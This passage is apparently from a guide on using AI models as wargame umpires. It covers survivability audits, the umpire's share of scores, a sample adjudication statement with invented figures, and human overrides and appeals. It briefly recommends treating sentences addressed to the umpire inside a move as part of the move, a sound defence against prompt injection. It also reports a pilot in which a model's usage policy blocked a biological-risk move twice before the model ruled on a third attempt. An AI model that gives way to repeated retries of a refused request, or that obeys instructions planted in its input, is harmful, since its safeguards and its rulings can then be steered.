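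When the games are meant to test a hypothesis, it is better to let the model rule without interruption and have people do their checking before and after the games. A person who corrects rulings in some games but not in others adds another difference between them. League and Dawson say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lacked adequate statistics, allowance for error or enough control games. Using a model as umpire makes it practical to run the extra games, but researchers still have to design the controls.

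For games that evaluate AI players, Epstein proposes a "survivability audit", in which the designer shows that an AI had another workable option before reporting that it "chose" some behaviour. In the seized-ship game, the designer could have a scripted Blue player make only peaceful moves for 50 games. If it never recovers the ship, AI players' use of force in that game shows little about their character. The players also must not have access to the umpire's instructions or the ledger, and the software should treat any sentence addressed to the umpire within a move as part of the move, not as an instruction.

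### Why a cap on the umpire's share may not settle a ranking

Epstein's division of work between a ledger and an umpire can also limit how much of a game's score the umpire controls. Software awards points for things it can check, such as money spent or deadlines met, and the umpire awards the rest.

Suppose the ministry scores three plans out of 100, of which the umpire controls 15 points. These are invented averages:

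| Plan | Ledger (out of 85) | Umpire (out of 15) | Total | Possible total under any umpire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private offer | 60 | 11 | 71 | 60 to 75 |
| Public pressure | 58 | 8 | 66 | 58 to 73 |
| Naval escort | 42 | 6 | 48 | 42 to 57 |

The naval escort comes last whoever umpires, because even the full 15 points from the umpire would bring it only to 57. The order of the first two plans depends on the umpire. A different umpire could give the private offer 6 points and public pressure 12, and public pressure would then win by 70 to 66. In general, one plan is certain to stay ahead of another only if its lead in the ledger is larger than the umpire's share. The umpire can also decide whether a plan reaches a pass mark. If a plan needs 65 points and has 60 from the ledger, it passes only if the umpire gives it at least 5.

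This calculation assumes that no ruling affects the ledger, which is rarely true in a wargame. Points count as mechanical only if they would be the same under every possible ruling. Suppose 20 of the ledger's points are for recovering the ship. The software can check where the ship is, but the ship is there because the umpire ruled that the minister would accept the offer. The umpire therefore controls those 20 points too, which brings the total to 35. If the private offer earned 14 of the 20 points, public pressure 10 and the escort 8, removing them leaves mechanical scores of 46, 48 and 34. The largest lead is now 14 points, far less than 35, so even the escort's last place is no longer certain.

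### An adjudication statement for the seized-ship game

Epstein proposes that every study with an AI judge publish an adjudication statement, a short, eight-item account of how the judge worked. Here is one for an invented study in which the ministry plays 90 games with each of the three plans. The umpire rules on 2,160 of the 3,240 moves in these games. Blue recovers the ship in 63 games with the private offer, 45 with public pressure and 36 with the escort.

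| Item | The ministry's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Method | Semi-rigid. A table sets the difficulty, and the umpire may move it by up to two points with a stated reason. It may answer "not sure", which it did 43 times, and a duty expert then ruled. |
| 2. Umpire | The exact version of the model and its provider; temperature 1; the reasoning setting; replies of at most 4,000 word fragments; direct calls without tools. The software asked again after 19 unreadable replies. The model never refused. |
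| 3. Instructions and order | Full text in an annex. The umpire received rival moves in both orders, and the software averaged the odds. |
| 4. Agreement | A model from another developer ruled on 400 of the same moves, with the same dice. It changed 9 per cent of outcomes. |
| 5. Umpire's share | 15 of 100 points directly, or 35 with the points for recovering the ship. |
| 6. Human audit | Three former diplomats with no part in the study ruled on 60 moves without seeing the umpire's rulings. Their median odds changed 14 outcomes, 11 of them for private offers. |
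| 7. Load-bearing rulings | "The private offer recovers the ship more often than public pressure" rests on 180 rulings, one in each game. "The escort costs most" rests on none, because the rules fix the costs. |
| 8. Noise floor | 5 per cent for the umpire and 6 per cent for the second model, on the same 400 moves. |

The private offer leads by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the lead is probably not luck. The two models differ by about 3.5 points more than noise would produce, which is not alarming. But the lead depends on a single ruling in each game, and the diplomats disputed the umpire's rulings on private offers far more than its other rulings. The ministry can safely report which plan costs most. It should not report that the private offer works best until it has replaced the umpire's odds for that move with the diplomats' and checked that the lead remains.

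The noise floor, the second umpire and the human audit all take new work, though Epstein says a study can fill in every item except the noise floor from its existing records. Epstein's own statement has gaps where the experiment didn't record the details, so a designer should draft the statement before the first game, while there is still time to log the details it requires.

Item 4 is different when a panel rules. Epstein suggests also checking how much the panel depends on any one member, by leaving out each member in turn and recalculating the median. In the experiment, leaving one out changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average, and no member had much more influence than the others. But all four models ran through the same serving route, so a fault there could have affected every member at once, and the statement should disclose such connections.

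The eight items come from AI evaluation, where people seldom change a judge's scores during the test. A wargame report needs a ninth item stating who could overrule the umpire, how often they did so, and who benefited.

### Overrides and appeals

A human override catches mistakes that are obvious to an expert, such as a ship that crosses an ocean overnight, and provides a ruling when the model refuses to give one. In a pilot for Epstein's experiment, a model's usage policy twice blocked a move that touched on biological risk before the model ruled on the third attempt. None of the 3,421 calls in the main experiment was refused, but a game about a pandemic might lead to many refusals.

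Overrides can make a game less fair even while they make its rulings more accurate. Suppose 200 rulings contain 20 mistakes, ten that favour diplomacy and ten that favour force. A reviewer who believes in diplomacy notices eight of the mistakes that favour force, because they look odd, but only two of those that favour diplomacy. After the corrections only ten mistakes remain, but eight favour diplomacy and two favour force, so they no longer cancel out.

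Several rules limit this bias. Reviewers should see a random sample of rulings as well as those that look strange, and they should not know the die roll. They should change only the odds and leave the outcome to the die roll, because changing the outcome directly means choosing who wins. The software should keep both the model's odds and the reviewer's, so that an analyst can recalculate the findings without the overrides. A finding that holds only with the overrides depends on the reviewer's judgment as much as on the game.

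An instructor has good reasons to break these rules. When the Army War College's faculty changed outcomes to give students a particular problem, they improved the lesson. But the changed outcomes aren't evidence of whether the students' plans would have worked, so an instructor who wants to use the game's outcomes for grading or research has to mark every turn that was changed for this reason.

An appeal lets the player start the correction. Players often know their own plan better than the umpire does, and they may notice a condition the umpire overlooked. Epstein also mentions a rule of thumb among wargamers, with no traceable published source, that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost. His software can allow one reply before the die roll, which could test this in a live game.

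Appeals favour people who like to argue. If one team contests every unwelcome ruling and the other is too polite or too junior to do so, the first will gain an advantage even if every reversal is correct. The designer can give both teams the same number of appeals, perhaps two a game, and ask them to appeal before the roll, though skilled arguers will still benefit more.

Separating disputes about facts from disputes about judgement also helps. During the Army War College's exercise, people kept asking how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours and how much ammunition Guam holds. The faculty want a guide with agreed figures, partly to stop competitive students from "calling foul". Teams should be able to appeal such points without penalty, because anyone can look up the answer. Judgements such as whether the minister would accept the offer can't be checked this way, so an appeal should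 go to someone other than the umpire that made the ruling, such as a person or a second model that receives the objection without the player's name or rank.
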